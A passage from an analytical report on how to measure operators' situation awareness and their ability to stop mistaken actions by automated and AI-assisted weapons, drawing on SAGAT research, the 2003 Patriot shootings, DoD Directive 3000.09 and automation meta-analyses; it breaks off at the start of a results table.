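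### Comparing SAGAT and SPAM

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared the two methods across published studies. The table gives its main results as later papers report them.

| Result | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which the method detected a difference that theory predicted | 85.5% of 152 studies | 64% |
| The same, counting only studies that used SAGAT as intended | 94% of 64 studies | – |
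| Studies in which questioning harmed performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
| Average correlation with performance | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The top row gives SAGAT qualified support. When a study failed to detect a predicted difference, Endsley counted that against the measure, but the prediction may have been wrong, since a new display may not have improved anyone's awareness. The 94% figure excludes studies that departed from the recommended procedure, for example by questioning operators only at the end. That is a fair way to judge the method at its best, but a hurried test team shouldn't expect the same result.

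Surprisingly, the figures suggest that asking a question during the mission is more disruptive than stopping it, perhaps because SPAM gives the operator another task while the drones keep flying, whereas the operator has no mission tasks during a SAGAT freeze. However, there are few studies. Even if SAGAT did harm in one study out of five, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing no harm in 11 studies.

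The correlations with performance are the weakest part of the comparison. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, showed that Endsley had averaged only the results that were statistically significant or nearly so. In 38 of the 46 papers she had used to assess how well awareness predicts performance, they found 241 correlations, more than half of which were not statistically significant. With all 241 included, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that is associated with awareness, so the correction reduces that share from about 21% to about 8%.

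Endsley also gave each paper a score for whether awareness predicted performance, and a single significant result was enough for full marks. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, each of these has a 41% chance of being significant. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79%. A typical paper would therefore probably get full marks even though most of its correlations were likely not to be significant.

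Endsley selected results because, she argued, not every kind of awareness matters to every measure of performance. She is right about that, since knowing the convoy's position won't help an operator restore a data link. But she could have decided which pairs of awareness and performance measures were relevant before looking at the results. She used statistical significance to decide, which made it almost impossible for the evidence to count against her.

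Even the corrected figure may be too high, because it leaves out non-significant results that the original papers didn't report in detail. However, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance.

Bakdash and colleagues' criticism concerns only prediction, so it does little to weaken the case for SAGAT over SPAM. That case relies heavily on reviews by SAGAT's inventor, although the studies she reviewed came from many researchers. In a simulator, SAGAT is the better choice for finding out which of two interfaces leaves operators better informed. It cannot show that the better-informed operators will complete the mission, so testers have to measure mission completion separately.

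### SART and the arithmetic of awareness

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, is a questionnaire on which operators rate themselves. The ratings fall into three groups: how well they understood the situation, how much of their attention it demanded and how much attention they had to give. *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)* gives the formula for combining them:

Awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

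Demand and supply measure workload rather than knowledge. SART is unsuitable for studying whether reducing workload also reduces operators' awareness, because its formula raises the awareness score when demand falls. The invented scores below illustrate the problem.

| Interface | Understanding | Demand | Supply | SART score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Easier to use | 15 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
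| Easier to use, with the link indicators removed | 11 | 9 | 15 | 17 |
| As demanding as the original, but needs more concentration | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

The easier interface scores 21, although the operator understands no more than before. Removing the link indicators lowers the operator's reported understanding, yet the score is still two points higher than the original interface's. A researcher who looked only at the totals would conclude that hiding information had improved awareness.

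The last row shows that if a confusing display makes the operator concentrate harder, SART also counts the extra attention as awareness. This may explain why SART scores rise with NASA-TLX workload scores in some studies, even though the demand part of the formula lowers the SART score. Because workload can distort the score in either direction, researchers cannot use a simple correction to remove its effect.

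Reporting the three parts of SART separately avoids the arithmetic, but the understanding score is still the operator's opinion of his own understanding. If he thinks Drone 3's frozen picture is live, he will honestly report that he understands the situation well. People also tend to rate their awareness higher after a success. Most of the studies that compared SART with factual questions found no significant correlation between the two.

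*Measuring Situation Awareness* concludes that self-ratings mainly reflect confidence. Confidence is worth measuring, as long as testers also check whether the operator is right. An operator who is wrongly confident about Drone 3 has no reason to check it, whereas an unsure operator probably will. SART remains popular because it is inexpensive, doesn't interrupt the task and works for any job. Researchers still used it in a 2026 study of touch feedback.

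### Following the eyes

Eye trackers record where an operator looks, how often and for how long. Unlike questions, they can follow attention through the whole mission without interrupting it. For the four drones, a tester could measure how long the operator took to look at the indicator after Drone 3's signal dropped, and the longest he went without looking at any one drone.

Using eye tracking to measure situation awareness means assuming that an operator notices what he looks at. But an operator thinking about a convoy can stare at a frozen picture without noticing that it has frozen. He can also learn about a failing link from an audible alarm without looking at the screen. Eye tracking mainly measures perception, since two operators with identical eye movements may disagree about whether a ridge or the camera is causing the problem.

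*Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, reviews studies that compared bodily signals with more direct measures of situation awareness. Ten of the eye-tracking studies used SAGAT or a variant of it, and four found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure. This is weak support for eye measures, because a study that tests several of them has several chances to find a correlation. Measures that people control, such as how long they look at something, did better than blinking and pupil size.

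Eye tracking also works less reliably outside the laboratory, where the light changes. It is most useful for explaining a wrong answer on SAGAT. If the operator didn't know that Drone 3's link was failing, the eye data can show whether he looked at the indicator.

### Measuring awareness in a live exercise

None of these methods fits easily into the final tests US systems go through before reaching the troops. The tests are meant to resemble combat, and testers cannot freeze a real drone in the air. Green and colleagues report that testers mostly measure awareness with surveys, which give an incomplete picture and don't correlate strongly with mission performance.

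Testers can ask an expert to watch the operator and rate his awareness. Ratings on one such scale, designed for platoon leaders in urban combat, agreed with SAGAT scores in a study of 14 infantry participants. But the observer sees only behaviour, so an operator who silently realises that Drone 3 will fly home and decides that nothing needs doing looks the same as one who hasn't noticed.

Green and colleagues suggest adding a simulated exercise, lasting less than a day, in which testers can stop the action and ask questions. They also propose scoring reports that soldiers already make. Before a mission, commanders list the essential facts they want about the enemy and the terrain. If testers place 50 such facts in the exercise area, they can measure how many the operator reports, how accurately and how quickly.

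This method has the great advantage of adding nothing artificial to the operator's work, but Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated it. It would also miss much of what matters with drones, because commanders' lists concern the enemy and the terrain. An operator could report all 50 facts without knowing what Drone 3 will do when its link fails, so the testers would have to add reports on the state of the automation.

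### Does the concept explain anything?

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness is a scientific concept. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that it is an everyday idea that seems to explain failures but only renames them. Suppose an investigator asks why the operator missed Drone 3's failing link and is told that he had lost situation awareness. If the only evidence for the loss is that he missed the link, the explanation is circular. It also can't be tested, because every failure of this kind would count as confirmation.

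People do describe loss of situation awareness as a cause. AGARD's *Situational Awareness*, the proceedings of a 1995 symposium held by NATO's aerospace research group, refers in its summary to incidents with deaths "as a result of loss of Situation Awareness". An engineer can't tell from that wording what to change.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who devised the four-stage framework for automation, defended the concept of situation awareness in 2008. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure awareness through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports. They also argued that awareness is distinct from performance. If they are right, it should be possible to find people who have good awareness but perform poorly, or the reverse.

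An operator can have good situation awareness and still make a bad decision. Suppose a tester freezes the mission and asks an operator about Drone 3. The operator correctly answers that the link is failing, that the drone will fly home and that the convoy will reach an unwatched stretch of road. When the mission resumes, he lets the convoy go ahead anyway because he is impatient, and it drives into an ambush.

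A second operator sees the frozen picture and blames the camera. He orders the drone to climb, hoping for a better view. The climb takes it above the ridge, the link recovers and the convoy gets through, even though he would have failed the same questions.

A tester could not describe either case without contradiction if awareness were only another name for success. SAGAT makes both descriptions possible because it records the operator's answers before anyone knows how the mission will end. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens have the better argument here. The modest correlation of 0.29 also fits their position, since two measures of the same thing should correlate much more strongly, even allowing for measurement error.

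Dekker and Hollnagel's objection can still apply if testers choose questions after the outcome is known. After the ambush, a defender of the concept could say that the first operator didn't understand the danger, because someone who did would have stopped the convoy. The tester could then invent a question that the operator would have failed. With enough freedom to add questions afterwards, anyone can attribute any bad decision to a loss of awareness. Endsley's selection of significant results shows that experienced researchers can make a similar mistake with statistics.

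Testers can prevent this by deciding before the mission starts which questions to ask, which answers are correct, and which results would count against the interface. They also have to accept that some informed operators will fail, because in Endsley's model awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. A single failure therefore cannot test the model, but a long series of missions in which better-informed operators did no better than others would be evidence against it.

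Accident investigators seldom have this protection, because nobody froze the mission to question the operator. They have to infer what he knew from what he did, and they already know that the mission ended badly. *Measuring Situation Awareness* repeats Dekker's 2015 warning against using the term "situation awareness" to blame people after an accident. If an investigator instead reports, for example, that the signal indicator was four millimetres high and that the operator last looked at it 90 seconds before the link failed, the designer has something to fix.

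## Situational control and how it could be measured

An operator can answer every question about a situation correctly and still be unable to change it. Suppose the software of an air-defence system guarding a supply depot labels a returning friendly drone as hostile because its identification beacon is broken. The system will launch an interceptor unless the operator cancels, and nobody can call the interceptor back after launch.

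The operator has situational control only if he can save the friendly drone. To save it, he needs the authority to intervene, a working means of doing so, enough understanding to choose well, and enough time.

### Taking away one condition at a time

Suppose the unit's rules allow only battalion headquarters to cancel a launch. The operator sees the mistake and has a cancel button, but he has to radio for permission, and the interceptor launches while he waits. An operator who expects punishment for a wrong cancellation may hesitate just as long, even if the rules allow him to act.

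Now suppose the operator has the authority, but jamming blocks the link between his console and the launcher, so the button does nothing. Even a working button can be of little use. If the only available command shuts down the whole system during a real attack, he can save the friendly drone only by leaving the depot undefended. He needs an option that leads to a better result than not intervening.

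If he has the authority to cancel and a working button, but his screen shows only a red symbol and the word "hostile", he has no reason to cancel. He might cancel anyway and save the drone, but only by luck, and cancelling without a reason could also let a real attacker through.

Finally, he may have everything except time, because the warning reaches him two seconds before launch.

Situational control is an ability, and an operator who meets all four conditions for it can still choose badly. The impatient operator who knowingly let the convoy drive down an unwatched road could have stopped it, so he had situational control but misused it. A bad outcome therefore doesn't prove that the operator lacked control.

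Control also depends on the event. The same person at the same console may be able to stop an attack on a slow drone but not one on a fast jet. Anyone who claims that a weapon is under human control should therefore say which actions a person can stop and how quickly.

### How it differs from similar ideas

Situation awareness can give operators the understanding they need to control a system, but they also need the authority to act, a communications link to the system and enough time. Trust affects whether operators use the control they have. Operators who trust the software completely won't check the label it assigns, and those who distrust it may cancel launches against real attackers.

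Testers can't measure situational control by asking operators how much of it they have, because operators can feel in control when they are not. A cancel button that has lost its connection feels the same as a working one until the operator needs it. Operators may also feel in control because the machine has always done what they would have done.

Legal responsibility can fall on people who had no control. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. Holding the operator responsible for a launch does not give them more time to prevent it.

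"Meaningful human control" is a policy standard for the use of lethal force. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that its theoretical, practical and legal ambiguities remain unresolved. In one philosophical account from 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that a system should respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, and that its actions should be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

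A weapon could meet both of those conditions after a commander has carefully limited its targets, area and running time, even if nobody can stop it once it starts. The commander would have meaningful control under this account, but nobody would have situational control over an individual attack. Situational control also applies to actions that don't involve force, such as recalling an unarmed drone.

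Governments have mostly described the human role in looser terms. The US phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, and Britain's 2022 defence AI policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". At UN talks in 2026, the US and Russia secured the removal of a draft requirement for a person to verify AI-selected targets before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report. Even that requirement would not have specified how much time and information the person should have.

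### A time budget

Suppose the launch at the depot becomes irreversible 12 seconds after the software labels the aircraft. The invented figures below show how long the operator needs to stop the launch with each of two displays.

| Step | Original display (seconds) | Improved display (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 5 | 1 |
| Understanding that the label is wrong | 6 | 3 |
| Deciding to cancel | 3 | 3 |
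| Pressing the button | 1 | 1 |
| Sending the command over the data link | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 9 |
| Time margin (12 minus the total) | −4 | 3 |

With the original display, the operator has a veto but uses it 4 seconds too late. The improved display sounds an alarm and shows why the software applied the label. He sees at once that the aircraft has no beacon signal but is following the planned route home, and he has 3 seconds to spare.

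Even an instantaneous button and data link would save only 2 seconds, and the operator would still be 2 seconds late. Faster noticing alone would cut the total to exactly 12 seconds, which leaves no margin.

An operator with a positive average margin can still be late, because response times vary. Suppose the total time with the improved display averages 9 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. If the times follow a bell curve, the operator will be late for about 16% of launches. To be late only once in 100 launches, he would need an average margin of about 7 seconds. Real reaction times often include some very slow responses, so the actual rate of late responses could be higher.

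The designer could also extend the deadline. If the system waited 18 seconds before launching, the operator would have 2 seconds to spare even with the original display, but a real attacker would have 6 more seconds to approach. Requiring approval instead of allowing a veto would save the friendly drone when the operator is slow, but could leave the depot exposed to a real attack.

### Control modes

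The time budget assumes that the operator works through the problem in order. Erik Hollnagel, who has criticized the use of situation awareness to explain failure, described four modes in which people control their actions. These modes are points on a continuum, and people can move between them during a single mission.

| Mode | What the operator at the depot does |
|---|---|
| Scrambled | Panics and presses buttons almost at random |
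| Opportunistic | Reacts to whichever alert is loudest or brightest |
| Tactical | Follows a known procedure, checking the beacon, route and speed before deciding |
| Strategic | Looks ahead, sees that friendly drones will return at two o'clock and changes the settings before they arrive |

In Hollnagel's model, people's control mode depends partly on how much time they believe they have. An operator who has 12 seconds but thinks he has 4 may skip the checks and react to a red symbol. He could finish well before the deadline and still make the wrong choice. A tester who recorded only his speed would count this as good control.

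The strategic operator gains the most because he starts before the 12 seconds begin. A display that shows when friendly drones are due back could help him more than one that makes the cancel button easier to find. The modes are harder to use as a measure because an observer has to infer the operator's mode from his behaviour, and a practised expert may appear to be merely reacting.

### Observability, predictability and directability

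The modes describe the operator, but designers also need to know which properties of the machine make it controllable. Matthew Johnson and colleagues named three in their work on coactive design, an approach to building machines that treats people and machines as dependent on each other. Observability means others can see the relevant parts of the machine's state and knowledge. Predictability means they can anticipate its actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means they can influence what it does.

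*Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication* (Fout and Ploski, 2018) applied these properties to Marine units that include robots. The Marine Corps wanted to add robots without adding to the Marines' cognitive load. Fout and Ploski asked what information a small team and its robots would need to exchange with higher headquarters, and proposed design principles and possible measures for evaluating the interface. Their thesis doesn't establish that units with such interfaces perform better.

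Each property affects a different part of the time budget. At the depot, an observable system reduces the time the operator needs for noticing and understanding, because he can see the reason for the label. If the system is predictable, he knows in advance that it treats any aircraft without a beacon as hostile, and can warn the crew of a drone whose beacon is broken. Directability determines whether he can cancel one launch or has to shut everything down. His authority comes from the unit's rules and from how his superiors treat people who use their authority, not from any of these three properties.

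### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border hit a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's identification system was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them.

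The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The Patriot crew therefore had the authority, the means and some time to hold fire, but little reason to doubt the label. A longer countdown might have helped by giving the system time to correct the label, but only if the crew had also been trained to wait.

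The F/A-18 case involved a different misunderstanding. US Central Command found that the battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that an order to ready the launchers was not meant as an order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The people involved could influence the system but did not anticipate what their command would cause it to do.

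In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. The board recognised that a heavy missile attack would require this automation, but Iraq had launched few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training.

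In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, blamed two decisions for the crews' part in the shootings. Designers and the Army had automated tasks without enough thought about what would be left for the crews to do, and training relied on routine drills instead of building the expertise to question the system. He doubted that people could reliably supervise a highly automated weapon just because they had been assigned to do it.

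Hawley's explanation fits the British findings on training, but both were reconstructed after the shootings. Investigators knew by then that the aircraft were friendly, and nobody had measured the crews' vigilance or understanding before they fired. The case for better training and displays is still strong, because the investigators identified specific gaps that the Army could fix, but we cannot tell from the shootings how often a better-prepared crew would have stopped the launch.

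### What the Pentagon requires of the interface

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For the interface, it has three requirements:

- Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, for instance because it clearly indicates which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform.
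- It must give transparent feedback on the system's status.
- It must provide clear procedures for turning system functions on and off.

The first requirement in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) was only that trained operators could readily understand the interface. The requirement became more specific in 2023, with a clearer division of tasks. That division would have been relevant in the F/A-18 case, where the crew needed to know that making the launchers ready would let the system fire.

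The interface requirements cover the means of control and part of the understanding, but not time. The operator at the depot could have a clear display and a well-marked cancel procedure and still be 4 seconds late. Elsewhere, the directive requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request further operator input. That limits how long and how far the weapon can act, but it doesn't guarantee that the operator can respond before a mistaken launch.

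The directive comes closest to a time requirement when it defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can intervene and stop an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". This requirement is close to situational control, and a tester could turn it into a time limit once someone has decided how much damage is unacceptable. Meeting the definition also lets a weapon skip the directive's special senior review if it defends occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks and fires at objects such as drones, not at people.

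The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles. It would apply to the depot's interceptors but not to the unarmed drones monitoring the convoy route, although losing control of those drones could also lead to deaths.

The 2023 wording may be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, making the update due by 3 September 2026. It is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon had issued it by December, so buyers should check for a newer text before copying these requirements into a contract.

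Official descriptions of the policy can suggest more human control than it requires. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. But the 2023 text allows weapons to select and attack targets without further human approval if they have passed the senior review or are exempt from it. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons can already run fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous.

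US targeting doctrine may also be moving towards faster systems with less direct approval. A revision approved in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In those systems, the operator's time margin would determine whether monitoring could prevent a mistake.

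### Interfaces that are harder to use

Puscas concludes that an interface can provide effective control only if it is highly usable and its operators have enough training. AI makes both harder, because more capable weapons tend to need more complicated interfaces, and if a system keeps learning after delivery, its operators have to keep updating their expectations of what it will do.

One proposed remedy is a display that explains how the AI reached its conclusion. Puscas supports such displays but warns that they add complexity and can compromise control. For example, if an explanation takes 4 extra seconds to read, the improved display at the depot goes from having a 3-second margin to exceeding the time budget by 1 second.

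Puscas interviewed specialists, including Endsley, and drew several examples from automated road vehicles. Her findings are a sound guide to what a tester should look for, but they do not measure how well soldiers control weapons.

Her study also describes two forms of control that don't depend on quick reactions. Commanders can limit the weapon itself, for example by restricting the types of target it may attack, and they can limit where and when they use it. If the system could not fire along the friendly drones' return route, the operator at the depot would not need to stop the launch in 12 seconds. But an attacker might learn to use that route, and the operator would need a way to remove the restriction. Puscas notes that interfaces let people step in when other forms of control fail or conditions change.

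### Approval in name only

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that the war in Ukraine has already worn away the conditions that make human approval meaningful. Its main example is Avengers, Ukrainian software that analyses video from drones and other cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still have to validate the targets, and the article asks when exhausted staff start to "rubber-stamp" recommendations they cannot properly check.

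The argument is sound as a warning. A person who approves targets without time to examine them has authority and a working button but lacks two of the four conditions. But the figure of 12,000 assets, about one every 50 seconds, day and night, does not show that this is happening. A single reviewer could not keep up, but ten reviewers on duty at all times would each have more than eight minutes per asset. Many of the assets may also never become targets. The article shows that approval could become a formality, but it does not show how often this happens because it does not report how many people review the assets, how long they take or how often they reject a recommendation.

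A high approval rate is also ambiguous. If reviewers accept 99% of recommendations, they may have stopped checking, or the software may be right 99% of the time. A tester could distinguish between these cases by inserting known errors among the recommendations during an exercise. If reviewers approve the errors as often as the correct recommendations, their approval is no evidence that a recommendation is correct.

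The article makes a different argument about Octopus, a Ukrainian drone that intercepts Russian drones without a person approving each attack. During a mass attack, more people could die if the drone waited for approval than if it acted within fractions of a second under preset rules. The Defense Science Board accepted a similar argument for Patriot under heavy missile attack.

Nobody can have situational control over an individual interception at that speed. A commander may still have it over the defence as a whole, if he can see that the drones are attacking the wrong aircraft and can stop the next launch. Describing Octopus this way is more honest than adding an approval button that nobody has time to use. The argument is weaker when friendly aircraft are nearby, as they were around Patriot in 2003, because an interception that nobody can stop may kill their crews.

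### Measuring intervention

Testers can measure situational control by introducing faults into a simulated mission and recording how operators respond. Three measures cover most of what matters: the share of faults that operators correct in time, the time margin for each fault, and the number of needless interventions.

The share of corrected faults is misleading by itself. Suppose a test at the depot includes 100 planned launches. The software has mislabelled a friendly aircraft in 20 of them, and the other 80 are correct. The table compares four imaginary operators.

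| Operator | Faults corrected in time | Needless interventions | Difference between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels every launch | 20 of 20 (100%) | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 points |
| Cancels nothing | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 0 points |
| Cancels half at random | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 0 points |
| Checks each aircraft | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 75 points |

An operator who cancels every launch corrects every fault but also lets every attacker through. Such an operator has the authority, means and time to intervene, but shows no sign of understanding which launches are wrong. Subtracting the rate of needless interventions from the rate of corrected faults reveals this problem, because an operator who intervenes regardless of the facts scores about zero.

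The difference gives equal weight to missed faults and needless interventions, which may not be equally serious. Shooting down a friendly crewed jet is worse than letting one small drone through, but cancelling an interception could lead to the depot being destroyed. Testers should therefore publish both rates and let commanders decide how to weigh them.

The results also depend on how common faults are. In the test, one launch in five was wrong. Suppose that in service only one in 1,000 is wrong and the careful operator keeps the same rates. In 1,000 launches he would have a 0.8 chance of correcting the single fault and would cancel about 50 correct launches, which is more than 60 needless cancellations for each fault corrected. He would probably also become less alert because real faults would be rare. A short test with many faults is therefore likely to overstate how well operators will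 do in service.

Testers should record the time margin for every fault, including negative margins. If an operator never responds, there is no response time to record, but leaving the fault out would overstate the average margin. Testers should count it as missed and report how often operators were late, along with the typical margin.

An intervention can also arrive in time but make no difference, for example because the software was about to correct its own label or because the operator cancelled the wrong launch. In a simulator, the tester can replay the same fault with the operator's command blocked. If the friendly drone still survives, the command did not save it. This is the most direct test of situational control because it compares the outcomes with and without the operator's command.

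When an operator fails to correct a fault, the records can show which condition failed. If he pressed cancel and the launcher never received the command, the means of control failed. If the command arrived after launch, he ran out of time. If he looked at the alert and let the launch proceed, the tester can freeze the test, as in SAGAT, and ask what he believed about the aircraft. If he recognised the error but was waiting for permission, the unit's rules need more attention than the display.

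Small tests give imprecise estimates. If an operator corrects 16 of 20 faults, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, even if each fault is an independent trial. Two interfaces that differ by ten percentage points in such a test may be equally good. Researchers would also need to check whether these measures predict how well operators intervene in realistic exercises.

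Testers cannot plant faults in combat, but they can record overrides, late commands and approvals that later proved wrong. The 2023 directive makes the Pentagon's chief operational tester responsible for setting standards for collecting data after weapons enter service. Some projects may not be ready to provide this data. The Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

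## Whether lowering workload reduces awareness

Many researchers who study how people work with machines expect automation to make the operator at the supply depot less likely to notice a mislabelled aircraft, even though it should give him more time to do so by taking over some of his other work. They argue that he turns his freed attention to something else and so knows less about the task he has handed over. In their account, when the automation fails, he is slow to notice and takes over badly, which is the out-of-the-loop problem.

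Lower workload explains a failed takeover only if all four steps hold. If an operator's awareness falls while workload stays the same, something else caused the drop, and giving the operator more to do may not help.

### When the display hides the problem

Awareness can also fall because the display leaves something out. Suppose a designer removes Drone 3's signal indicator to simplify the screen. The operator reports lower workload because he has less to read, but he misses the failing link even if he never looks away. Bart Russell of DARPA's EDGE programme warned about this loss. Suppose instead that the indicator stays but software has taken over the route planning, and the operator is answering messages when the signal drops. He again misses the failing link, although the information was on the screen.

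A tester who measured only workload and awareness could get the same results in both cases. Restoring the indicator would help the first operator, but the second already has one. In slides from 2000, Endsley listed changes in workload and changes in the interface as separate effects of automation.

Missing information can lead to safety events even when automation performs as designed, as Randall Mumaw points out in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024). He describes aviation cases in which the interface left the crew with an incomplete picture of the automatic flight system.

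One possible remedy is to show people what the automation is doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports experiments in which this helped people working with automation that controlled individual components. A further experiment did not find the same benefit for automation that carried out procedures, which suggests that missing information is not the whole problem.

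### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, is the classic statement of the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but then leave operators the tasks the designers could not automate. One of those tasks is taking over when something goes wrong, which is often the hardest part of the job.

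Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. When the readings swing, he can't tell whether the fault or his own correction is causing it, and trying to find out adds to his workload. Yet the person who takes over needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

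The supervisor also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over within seconds doesn't have that time. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she thought even good prior awareness would be useless and only a reliable automatic response would work.

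Some of Bainbridge's ironies of automation concern hidden information rather than attention. A control system can compensate for a growing fault, so even an attentive operator would see normal readings until the system can no longer cope. A drone that corrects for a failing motor without reporting it could mislead its operator in the same way.

Bainbridge also thought that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would almost never practise taking over. The first supervisors of an automated plant had learned the job by hand, but their successors would not have those skills.

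The paper is based on other people's research and on experience in industrial plants, and it reports no experiment of its own. One study it cites is evidence against the idea that automation frees attention. In 1980, Arye Ephrath found that a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

### The 1995 navigation experiment

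In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem with a navigation task in which an expert system helped participants make decisions. The five conditions ranged from manual control to full automation. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

Participants who had worked with more automation tended to have lower awareness and to decide more slowly after the failure. Keeping people involved in the decisions reduced the loss. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including lapses in monitoring and changes in the feedback people received. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from actively working out an answer to passively following the computer's.

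Participants' awareness fell in the experiment even though their workload ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions and they had no second task to take up their attention. This is hard to reconcile with the four-step argument. The experiment is evidence that automation can reduce awareness, but not that lower workload is the reason.

People remember an answer better when they produce it themselves, a finding psychologists call the generation effect. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, a talk given at NASA, Wickens (2021) cites this effect as one reason people respond poorly when automation fails. An operator who chooses Drone 3's route has to think about the ridge, but an operator can approve a suggested route without noticing the ridge. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke similarly argue, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive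 Engagement?*, that AI decision aids can turn a decision-maker into a passive supervisor.

Endsley got a different result in a later experiment with David Kaber, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people performed a simulated control task while the computer took over different parts of it. When the computer chose between the options, participants had lower workload and higher awareness. When the computer carried out the chosen action, participants performed best in normal conditions but recovered less well from failures. Lower workload and better awareness can therefore occur together, depending on which part of the job the computer does.

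### Combining 18 experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published a meta-analysis that statistically combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted the degree of automation as higher if the automation had more authority within a stage of the task or extended to a later stage.

Most of the original papers did not report how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the designs within each experiment, first from least to most automated and then by each outcome, such as workload. Designs that did not differ significantly on an outcome shared a rank.

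They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every increase in automation went with a higher rank on the outcome, −1 if every increase went with a lower rank, and 0 if there was no consistent trend.

Suppose an experiment compares drone interfaces with low, medium and high automation. After a failure, operators recover in 10, 11 and 20 seconds respectively, and only the 20-second result differs significantly from the others. Recovery is slower with more automation in two of the three pairs of designs, and the third pair is a tie, so the score is −2. Dividing this by √(3 × 2) to allow for the tie gives a tau of −0.82.

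Tau measures how consistently an outcome changes with automation, but not how much, so it would still be −0.82 if the third group had taken 60 seconds. In an experiment with only two designs, tau can only be 1, 0 or −1. It can also be 0 because an experiment had too few participants to detect a real difference.

The table gives the average tau for each outcome and the number of studies in which the outcome rose, stayed about the same or fell as automation increased.

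| Outcome | Average tau | p-value | Rose | No clear change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
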